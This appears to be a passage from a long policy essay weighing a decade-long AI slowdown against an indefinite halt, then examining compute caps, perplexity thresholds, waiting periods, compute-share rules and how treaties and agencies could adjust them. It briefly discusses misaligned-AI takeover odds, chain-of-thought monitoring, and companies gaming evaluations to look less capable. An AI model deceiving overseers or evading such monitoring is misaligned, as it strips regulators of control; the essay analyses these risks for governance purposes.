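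Training also gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1 million in ten years and $1,000 in twenty. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a small city, but they can't watch every university laboratory that could then afford to train such a model. Governments could slow this trend by restricting research and chips, but Alexander thinks that stopping it completely might require authoritarian measures or slowing economic progress in general. He adds that the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while people wait for AI that might help prevent them.

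None of these reasons favours exactly ten years, and most depend on how well people govern themselves in the meantime. Alexander makes an exception for the period after people have handed some control to AIs they know to be aligned. Those AIs could keep the agreement from breaking down, so he would be willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if they advised it.

### Why others would wait for as long as safety requires

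Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A is the best concrete vision of a good future that anyone has written, but doubts it would work. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and fears that people who had spent ten years preparing for it would build it anyway. At most, he hopes Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to make world leaders call a halt instead.

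Soares's argument is serious because Plan A depends on AI doing research that people may not be able to check. A thousand alignment papers a day would be worthless if they all contained the same subtle mistake. But for the same reason, it is hard to say how a halt should end. If alignment research done without powerful AI would take a hundred years, people who want to wait would need an agreement that lasts that long.

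In a discussion of the plan that the AI Futures Project started, a commenter proposed making a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by having the United States and China dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips, including the machines and the teams that know how to use them. If the agreement then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, and diplomats could use those years to reach a new agreement. The commenter also thinks the world tends to become more peaceful. France and Germany were enemies a century ago and are close partners now, and AGI might be much safer to build if the United States and China got on that well.

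One of Plan A's authors replied that the commenter's proposal might be as good as their own plan or better. His main doubt was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any. The commenter thought other countries would probably discover such a project and bomb it. Neither had much evidence. The proposal does weaken the argument that treaties decay, because an agreement's failure matters less if nobody can start racing for another ten years.

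Other people in the discussion wanted to use a long halt to make humans more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering, before anyone tried to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo answered that it would take at least about 40 years to noticeably raise the intelligence of the whole population, and that more intelligent people might not be more cautious, since many of those racing to build AGI today are already very intelligent.

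Kokotajlo prefers Plan A partly because he expects a halt to be harder to agree on and maintain, but says he might change his mind if it turned out to be easier. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 reports that the authors say the choice may depend on how optimistic someone is about the future of an agreement between the United States and China, and on their view of alignment. Someone who expects the agreement to last fifty years has much less reason to let AI reach the level of top experts in the first six years.

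### Lost benefits

A slowdown delays the medicine that superintelligence might bring. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, or 7.5% of the world's population. Assuming superintelligence would have saved all of them and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a ten-year delay saves lives overall only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 7.5 percentage points. A twenty-year delay has to reduce it by about 15 points.

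By Lifland's estimates, Plan A easily passes this test because it lowers the chance of a misaligned takeover from 75% to 28%. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 5% should reject a ten-year delay under the same test, since even perfect safety would lower the risk by only five percentage points. Disagreements about the delay, like much of the argument over racing, are often only about how large the danger is.

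The calculation exaggerates the harm of delay. Superintelligence would not end all deaths immediately, and the calculation, like Bostrom's, ignores future generations. Under Plan A, expert-level AI would also be curing diseases long before 2040. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035, and he thinks people who want faster progress would get more of it from the plan than they expect from an ordinary future. The objection is more serious for a halt at today's level. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo benefits, and their only reply is that people would keep today's AI, most of whose uses they have yet to explore.

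### Authoritarian enforcement

The technologist Ramez Naam calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism". He thinks its rules violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent tyranny, but says that people with good intentions caused much of the twentieth century's harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement would create some risk of this kind, though they think the present course is riskier.

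When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised a similar concern about a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would be a good way to stop such a president. A dictator would benefit most from an army of superintelligent AIs with no rival to check it, and a sudden leap in capability could give that army to whoever made the leap first. If progress is gradual, a lead of six months doesn't let anyone take over. If companies have to publish the values they train into their models, it is also harder for a president or a chief executive to make the models secretly loyal to one person.

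This is a good reply if superintelligence is near. If it isn't, governments would gain new powers over research to prevent a threat that didn't exist. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he doesn't know whether it is near. He suggests that both sides agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Such a deal would suit the incremental strategy, but thezvi doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have already ignored several supposed red lines.

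The danger also depends on how long the restriction lasts. Inspectors who visit a few hundred large data centres don't need to know what people do at home, but they might after thirty years of falling training costs. Someone who worries mainly about government power therefore has a reason to prefer a decade of slower progress to an indefinite halt, even if they would rather have neither.

### A ban that becomes permanent by drift

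A temporary halt might also never end. An official who lifts a ban takes the blame if something goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames an official who keeps it for a cure that nobody invented. Grace's strep A example shows how long a ban can last. Even the writer who thought dismantling the chip industry might be a good idea imagined negotiations about restarting AI dragging on without agreement.

Plan A's supporters can answer that their ceiling rises from 2030, so officials get used to raising it and the public sees the benefits. The pause at expert level could still last indefinitely, so the plan doesn't rule out a permanent ban either. But people would already have extremely capable AI by then, so they would be giving up much less.

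People who want a halt would say they mean to wait until it is safe, and that a long wait is better than extinction. That is reasonable if the risk is as high as they think. But "until it is safe" is too vague a rule for ending a ban unless someone decides in advance what evidence would count. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the compute limits later, and would require only a few countries to approve a change so that they could act quickly. Those countries would still have to agree on what counted as safe.

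### Entrenched incumbents

Restrictions can protect companies that are already ahead. Under a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that already had a larger model could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not train one to compete. This advantage would be smaller if newcomers could build on large models that anyone may download, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Plan A addresses this by requiring companies to publish their methods. Dozens of firms could then catch up with the leaders, who would lose their main advantage. Today's largest AI companies would therefore have more reason to oppose the plan than to use it for protection.

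The plan is less generous to other countries. The United States and China would set the ceiling, and Alexander describes the remaining governments as observers who don't really vote. In Hamamoto's account, the dividend for people outside the United States averages $1,200 in 2032, compared with $45,000 for an American. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't claim it is fair. India or Brazil might do better under the plan than in a race they had no chance of winning, but their governments would struggle to explain to voters why they helped enforce it.

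## Which policy variables could be adjusted

Changing AI policy in small steps requires knowing what counts as a small step, which is harder than it seems for most of the proposed variables. For example, if a government caps the compute for a single training run and never changes the number, the limit still slowly loosens, because better methods get more out of each operation every year.

Four kinds of proposal are specific enough to examine. They would limit the compute used in a training run, the capability of a model, how soon a company may use a new model for research, or the share of a company's compute that goes to research.

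| Variable | What people would measure | Who could set it | When it takes effect | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Operations in a training run | Governments, or companies by agreement | At the next training run | Models that companies trained under a looser cap |
| Capability limit | How well a model predicts text, plus other tests | Companies by agreement, or a regulator | When a model in training reaches the limit | Methods that researchers learned before the limit tightened |
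| Waiting period | Days between the end of training and use in research | One company alone, or a legislature | With the next new model | Research that the model did after the wait |
| Compute share | Fraction of compute that serves customers | One company alone, or a legislature | Within weeks, as companies reassign chips | Discoveries from earlier research |

### Compute caps

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a cap of C operations allows as much after t years as a cap of

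C × rᵗ

would have allowed at the start. With threefold improvement, the same compute does the work of three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. To keep the permitted capability where it was, a government would have to divide the cap by three every year. Even a government that was happy for effective compute to double each year would have to lower the cap by a third. So the governments in the earlier example, which raised their cap a little at a time, would in practice be taking much larger steps than the numbers in their rules suggested.

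The threefold estimate may be too low. A LessWrong post called *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate in its title. One commenter calculated from some of the post's figures that costs were falling 16- to 26-fold a year. The commenter thought this overstated the real improvement, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data over time, but still agreed that threefold was too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, also finds that efficiency has improved faster than earlier work estimated, though its results are broadly consistent with that work.

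| Yearly improvement in methods | What a fixed cap allows after two years | Time until it allows twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 7.6 months |
| 16 times | 256 times as much | 3 months |
| 26 times | 676 times as much | 2.6 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 2 months |

The high estimates describe catching up to a level that somebody else has already reached. That is easier than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Which row of the table applies therefore depends on where the cap is. Improvement would follow the faster rate under a cap far below today's best models, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because those better models already exist to copy from. With a cap at the frontier, it would probably be closer to the slower rate.

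To keep the effective compute allowed under a cap from doubling, a regulator would have to reset the cap every seven or eight months on the lowest estimate, and every two or three months on the higher ones. Quarterly reviews seem about right, since nobody knows which estimate to trust. A legislature could instead pass a law that cut the cap by two-thirds each year without another vote. But if the true improvement were sixteenfold a year, that schedule would still let effective compute grow more than fivefold a year. It would be safer for the regulator to measure the improvement regularly, for example by finding out how little compute a developer now needs to match a reference model, and adjust the cap to fit.

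Improvement may not be smooth either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He reasons that simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years and that AI might find many of them at once. A cap that was right when it was set could then be far too loose within months.

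Companies could also get around a cap while obeying it. They might divide one large training run into several that each fall below the limit, or use more compute after training. A model that fails a problem once may solve it if it can try a hundred times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that on several coding and mathematics benchmarks, most of the gains from this method required roughly exponential increases in cost. If each tenfold increase in compute added 20 percentage points to a model's score, going from 40% to 80% would cost a hundred times as much per problem. That would be too expensive for answering ordinary customers, but a company might well pay that much to solve a few important research problems.

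### OpenAI's evolving limits

A limit on capability would not loosen as methods improved. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model would still be over the limit. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of this kind on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as people became more confident in safety techniques and more capable themselves.

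OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. This is close to the incremental strategy, since developers would need evidence about each step before taking the next. Putting the burden of proof on developers is sensible if dangerous faults can stay hidden.

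OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to define the thresholds. Pachocki had argued for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He explains that developers mostly build AI by training a predictor on an enormous amount of data, then use other techniques to harness the resulting intelligence. He therefore thinks the quality of the predictor is the best guide to how far AI has come.

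### What perplexity measures

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to everything that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

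OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main results:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
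| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not seen |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a 37% probability, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

The scores have recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so developers may have very little time to agree on a limit before somebody passes it.

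The new rate is based on less than a year of results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

Even so, perplexity has a practical advantage over most tests because developers can check it repeatedly during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. With many other tests, they learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

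### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test sets, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not show which tasks a model can do. A model can also become more capable by writing out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning), without any improvement in perplexity. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because all text is partly unpredictable.

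The scores leave out the gains from reasoning, which is a serious flaw. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's score, they might have made nearly all of that progress without reaching the limit.

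People can partly solve the problem of comparing models from different companies. One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100 bytes of text equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 20 for each. If one divides the text into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score.

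Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This worked because both companies divide text in the same way and OpenAI let a competitor use its private test. For a general standard, developers would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

Evaluators would also have to watch for companies cheating to make their models look worse than they are. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under a limit they would want lower ones. If companies knew that the test consisted of computer code, they could leave much of the code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. Evaluators could make this harder by changing the test set without notice and by testing the finished model too.

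Perplexity also does not measure how capable an AI is relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. A score of 0.7, for example, does not show whether a model is twice or half as intelligent as a scientist. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI can surpass humans before it should be restricted. Developers can only observe what models do at each score and guess what will happen at the next. Pachocki accepts that the abilities OpenAI found at each level were not obvious in advance, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

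This makes it hard to choose a small step. Going from 0.91 to 0.89 might change very little, while going from 0.77 to 0.75 might produce a model that solves problems mathematicians have worked on for years. A cautious regulator could make the steps smaller as the scores fell, but would have to guess how much smaller.

The conditions for going further are also vague. Pachocki wants developers to wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the systems that read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. He does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that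 he also has not proposed a number for the first limit or a date.

I don't expect one company to settle all this in a blog post, and publishing the scores was useful whatever happens to the limits. But so far OpenAI has proposed a way to measure the speed of progress without proposing a limit on it. Perplexity seems most useful as a warning that a model may have new abilities, which evaluators then have to look for in other ways.

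### Waiting periods

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a rule it adopted without anyone else's agreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in general and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would make that length about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been. Stopping for 60 days would make it 29% shorter. The same pause has slightly more effect if progress is faster. *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, and at that rate a two-week stop would make the length about 9% shorter.

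A delay slows later growth only if it is repeated. After a single stop, like Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, later doublings still take four months each. But if every doubling includes a new 14-day stop, each one takes about four and a half months. Over two years, task length would grow about 42-fold instead of 64-fold. With a 60-day stop in every doubling, it would grow only 16-fold.

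Anthropic's wait recurs with each new frontier model, so in principle it changes the rate of progress. But these figures greatly exaggerate its effect, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast as they could without AI, and the old one lets them work 1.9 times as fast. If they use the old one for 14 days, they lose less than one day of progress at the new model's speed.

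The loss would be larger if each new model were much better at research than the last, which is what Amodei worries about most. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up AI research. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

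Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that his 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. If longer waits had a roughly proportional effect, companies would have to wait about six months with each new model to gain one year. This result comes from modelling events that nobody has seen, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the error would have to be much larger for a 14-day wait to change the date much.

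A waiting period also affects only the progress that comes from using new AI models in research. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' perplexity mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. If both are right, the same waiting period would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

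The better argument for 14 days may be that it gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences the next one. But there is no agreed method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor, so evaluators might reach the end of the 14 days without knowing what they were supposed to establish.

The rule has gaps. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a company could use a version from the week before training ended. It could also update a model so often that no version seemed new. It is also not always clear which research improves capabilities, since an engineer who uses a model to make training more reliable may also make training more efficient. A legislature that adopted a waiting period would need definitions that covered these cases.

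A company can lengthen or end a waiting period in a day, and it can easily see the direct effect by comparing how fast its researchers work before and after the new model becomes available. This makes the waiting period well suited to small steps. Anthropic could go from 14 days to 21 and then to 30, and publish what it learned each time.

### The share of compute for customers

Kokotajlo suggests that companies should use 80% of their compute for customers, one of several modest measures he thinks the United States could take before any agreement with China. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research organisation, argues in a Townhall opinion column that the president should persuade AI developers to commit at least 75% of their compute to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary people. He cites an estimate that they now spend less than 40% of it on inference.

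Thayer adds that Mark Zuckerberg has argued for devoting most compute to serving people, and that Meta has pledged to do so. "Most" could mean 51%, which would be a smaller change than either Thayer or Kokotajlo wants.

Such a rule is an attractive way to combine speed with caution, because it would let companies compete hard for customers while giving them less compute for building the next model. It would bring existing AI to more people and partly address Kokotajlo's complaint that companies have automated their own work before everyone else's. The rule may also become more effective over time. OpenAI writes that compute limits the pace of its research and could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If AI can write the code for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, the number that can be run depends on how many chips are available.

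But the rule limits only the share of compute that goes to research, and total compute is growing. Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the rule cuts this to 25%, so that research immediately loses more than half of its compute. If the company's total compute then grows two and a half times a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for inference hardware, research compute returns to its old level in less than a year. With Kokotajlo's figure of 20%, this takes about 14 months. After that, research compute keeps growing as fast as it would have without the rule, but from a lower starting point.

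Limiting research to a fixed share of compute would therefore also mostly cause a one-time delay. To slow the growth of research compute permanently, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit total compute. The rule might restrain a company more than the calculation suggests if the company struggled to sell enough to stay within the share, because its research could then grow only as fast as its customers' demand.

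Auditors can count chips and measure how long each one runs, but they would find it difficult to tell from this who benefits. The computing is nearly identical whether a customer or the company's own research agent asks a model to write software. Auditors would need records that connect each job to a paying customer or an internal team, and a way to check that the company had not falsified them.

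Some uses are ambiguous even with honest records. A company might have a model generate millions of worked solutions for later training and label the work as inference, although its purpose is research. It might sell cheap access to a subsidiary that does AI research, or give away useless services at night to raise its customer share. It could also calculate that share by chips, operations or spending, whichever looked best, since the three can differ.

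These problems are serious, but the rule can still be useful. Auditors could define research by its results, so that any compute whose output goes into training another model counts as research, whoever ordered it. They could also check a random sample of jobs and average the share over a quarter. Thayer thinks the outside evaluators whom companies have agreed to admit under the White House accord could do this, so no new agency would be needed. But checking accounts requires different skills from testing models, and the evaluators would need to see records for all of a company's data centres, including rented ones.

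80,000 Hours mentions equipment that would restrict a data centre to inference, and auditing tools that would protect privacy. The equipment would help prevent a company from secretly training a model on chips it had promised to its customers. It would not stop the company from using those chips to run research agents, which need only inference.

### When one limit pushes effort elsewhere

Companies facing any of these limits would look for progress the limit doesn't cover. Under a compute cap they might develop better methods, and under a perplexity limit they might improve reasoning. If they had to wait to use a new model, they could put more effort into getting good research out of the old one.

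For almost three years, most of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and later training, while the underlying predictor hardly improved. Then in 2026 the predictor began to improve quickly. No regulator forced these changes, but they show that AI can become much more capable by one route while another barely improves.

Testing limits one at a time can hide how much they would slow progress together. Suppose a company makes ten points of progress a year on some general measure of capability, from better pretraining and better reasoning together. Regulators limit pretraining for a year, the company moves its researchers to reasoning, and progress falls to nine points. The regulators then lift that limit and restrict reasoning instead. The researchers move back to pretraining, and progress is again nine points. Each limit seems almost worthless. But if the regulators had imposed both together,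 the researchers could not have switched to the unrestricted area, and progress might have fallen to four points.

Regulators could also make the opposite mistake. They might cap compute, see perplexity improve more slowly, and conclude that AI as a whole had slowed down, while companies made rapid progress on reasoning that the regulators weren't measuring. If the regulators then relaxed another rule because the cap seemed to be working, they would speed up AI while believing they were only removing excess caution.

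When the effect of one variable may depend on another, experimenters in other fields test combinations. A farmer who suspects that water and fertiliser work best together tries each one alone and both together on different plots. Countries could similarly try different combinations of AI rules, but there are few frontier developers to compare, and a company could move its research to whichever country had the loosest rules.

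Regulators would probably do better to tighten several limits together by small amounts, and to judge the result by how fast AI improves overall and how much of its own research it can do. They would then learn less about each limit's effects than they would by changing one institution at a time, as Popper wanted. They could recover some of that knowledge by varying a single limit later, once the others were tight enough that developers could not easily shift their effort elsewhere. They would also need to keep monitoring what they had not limited, because the next surprise would most likely come from there.

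## Institutions that could change a setting quickly

A regulator that wants to keep a compute cap from loosening may have to reset it every few months, and legislatures don't amend laws that often. The legislature would have to give another body the power to make these changes in advance. Governments already work this way when they set interest rates, ban chemicals or restrict exports of computer chips. Their experience gives some idea of how fast an AI authority could act and what could go wrong.

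### Four parts of the response lag

Before a correction takes effect, someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do about it, get the legal power to do it, and make companies comply. Suppose that noticing takes two months, deciding one month, legislating twenty months and enforcing one month. In those two years, capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. If an agency already has the legal power it needs, the other three steps take four months and capability only doubles. Noticing is then the longest step, and an inspector inside the company who spotted the problem a month sooner would reduce that growth to about 1.7-fold.

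Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two reasons to expect it to be worse for AI. A model may have abilities that even its developers don't know about, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

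Legislating is slow for political reasons as well. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it.

Some of this delay is useful because it lets people who would lose from a law find out about it and object. An authority that skips this stage saves the most time, but it has to get people's consent in some other way. Usually, a legislature agrees in advance on what the authority may change and by how much.

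### Treaties that change without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. A member proposes the change at least six months before a meeting. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change becomes binding six months after the formal notice goes out, even on countries that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

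In September 2007 the members used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years. The new dates became binding in May 2008. Limiting a chemical that the treaty doesn't yet cover takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately. Members agreed to add HFCs, another group of refrigerants, in October 2016. The amendment came into force in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

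An AI treaty could copy this division. Governments would choose what to limit, such as training compute, in a treaty they ratified once, and then adjust the limit at regular meetings. But the same amount of compute produces more capability every year, whereas a kilogram of refrigerant always does the same damage. Companies could also shift their effort from pretraining to reasoning, much like switching to a chemical the treaty didn't cover, and might gain several years before the treaty covered the new method. The United States and China also seem very unlikely to accept a lower cap imposed by a vote of two-thirds of the other countries. Changing the limit would probably require the consent of every country with frontier developers, which would make the process slower.

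The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare listed chemicals and admit inspectors, has a different shortcut. Members can change the lists without going through the usual amendment process. A member sends a proposal to the convention's organisation in The Hague, whose executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. Approved changes normally take effect after 180 days, so the procedure takes about a year even if everyone agrees.

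Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. The convention's member states approved their proposal and a related Russian one in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

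That delay mattered less than it might have, because the convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. This seems the most useful feature to copy. An AI law could impose a general duty not to train or run a model that its developer can't control, and add a list of specific tests and limits that officials update. A developer that used a dangerous method nobody had listed would still be breaking the law. Counting silence as consent would also work for AI, since it stops a proposal from failing because nobody acts on it. The lists would be less precise than the convention's, however. A laboratory can establish whether a sample contains a listed chemical, but there is no similar test for whether a model can deceive its overseers.

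### Interest rates and export licences

Central banks can act far faster than treaty members. Congress sets the US Federal Reserve's goals, mainly stable prices and high employment, but leaves the interest rate to a committee that normally meets eight times a year. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as COVID spread, the committee held an emergency meeting and cut its target rate by one percentage point, effective the next day.

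A year later the same committee was slow to act. American consumer prices were rising at 5% a year by May 2021, but officials expected the problem to pass and first raised rates in March 2022. Inflation peaked at about 9% that June. The committee had all the legal power it needed throughout those ten months, but it misread the evidence. An AI authority with ample powers could easily make the same mistake, especially if it had never seen the dangerous models.

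An AI authority could copy several features of central banks. Elected politicians would choose the goal and specialists would choose the setting. The specialists would meet on a fixed schedule, so that a review happened even when nobody was alarmed, and would publish their votes and reasons. Long terms of office would make it harder for a president to dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. But central bankers have a monthly inflation figure that nearly everyone accepts, and decades of data on what happens when they change rates. An AI authority would also have to check whether each company had complied, while central bankers don't need to because a higher rate makes borrowing more expensive for everybody.

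Export controls are closer to AI, since they already cover the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which goods exporters need a licence to sell abroad. Most American agencies have to publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. Congress has exempted export controls from that requirement and from the usual court review, so the bureau can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the main provisions were in force within two weeks. The bureau can act even faster by writing to a single company. In August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to get a licence to export two of its best products.

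Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that transferred data just slowly enough to escape the October 2022 rule. In October 2023 the bureau issued a new rule that took effect a month later and closed the loophole, which had lasted about a year. This is some reason to hope that an agency can keep correcting a technical threshold as companies work around it, though each correction may be slow.

The power to write rules without prior public comment would be fairly easy to extend to AI. Licensing would be harder to copy, because officials can stop a chip when it crosses a border, but a company can start using a new model for research without moving anything. To detect this, officials would need someone inside the company or equipment in the data centre.

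The table shows how much capability would have grown during four of these delays if it had doubled every four months.

| Change | Delay | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier phase-out of HCFCs, from the deadline for proposals to binding effect | 14 months | 11 times |
| New nerve agents on the lists, from proposal to effect | 20 months | 32 times |
| Rule closing the chip loophole, from Nvidia's new chip to effect | 12 months | 8 times |
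| First rise in US interest rates, from 5% inflation to the decision | 10 months | 5.7 times |

None of these would be fast enough to keep capability from doubling. If capability doubled every forty months, it would grow only 1.4 times even during the twenty-month delay, but somebody would first have to slow progress to that rate.

### What the European Commission may change

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have to assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can change the threshold with a delegated act, a regulation that the legislature has authorised in advance. It consults experts from the member countries, adopts the new number and notifies the European Parliament and the Council,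 which represents national governments. The change becomes law unless one of these two bodies objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

Parliament and the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. This is a sensible compromise because elected representatives keep a veto but don't have to pass anything. The procedure would let capability grow 1.7-fold during the three months, plus any growth while the Commission was deciding. However, the threshold determines only which developers have these duties, and moving it would not limit how capable a model may be. The Commission can therefore quickly change who is supervised, but it has no comparably quick way to change the pace.

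The Commission also can't change some parts of the Act. Winter and Bullock point out that the legislature decided the Act would regulate models instead of the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has made a new one with its own obligations, and the Commission can't settle this by rewriting the law to regulate companies.

They prefer to let an agency define which models count as frontier models, and give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Earlier versions had allowed officials to update the definition,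 and the fixed threshold was probably there to reassure small companies that the bill would never cover them. Businesses like a rule they can plan around, and a flexible definition makes planning harder even when officials use it well.

The European Union has changed its AI rules quickly, but the change loosened them. Duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. The delay took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

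This comparison is a little unfair, since postponing a date is easier than writing a long law, and the Commission had a practical reason for delay because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Even so, the legislature postponed the duties six days before they were due to start. Legislators seem able to act quickly when companies face an imminent cost, but a possible AI disaster has no such deadline.

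### The White House Accord

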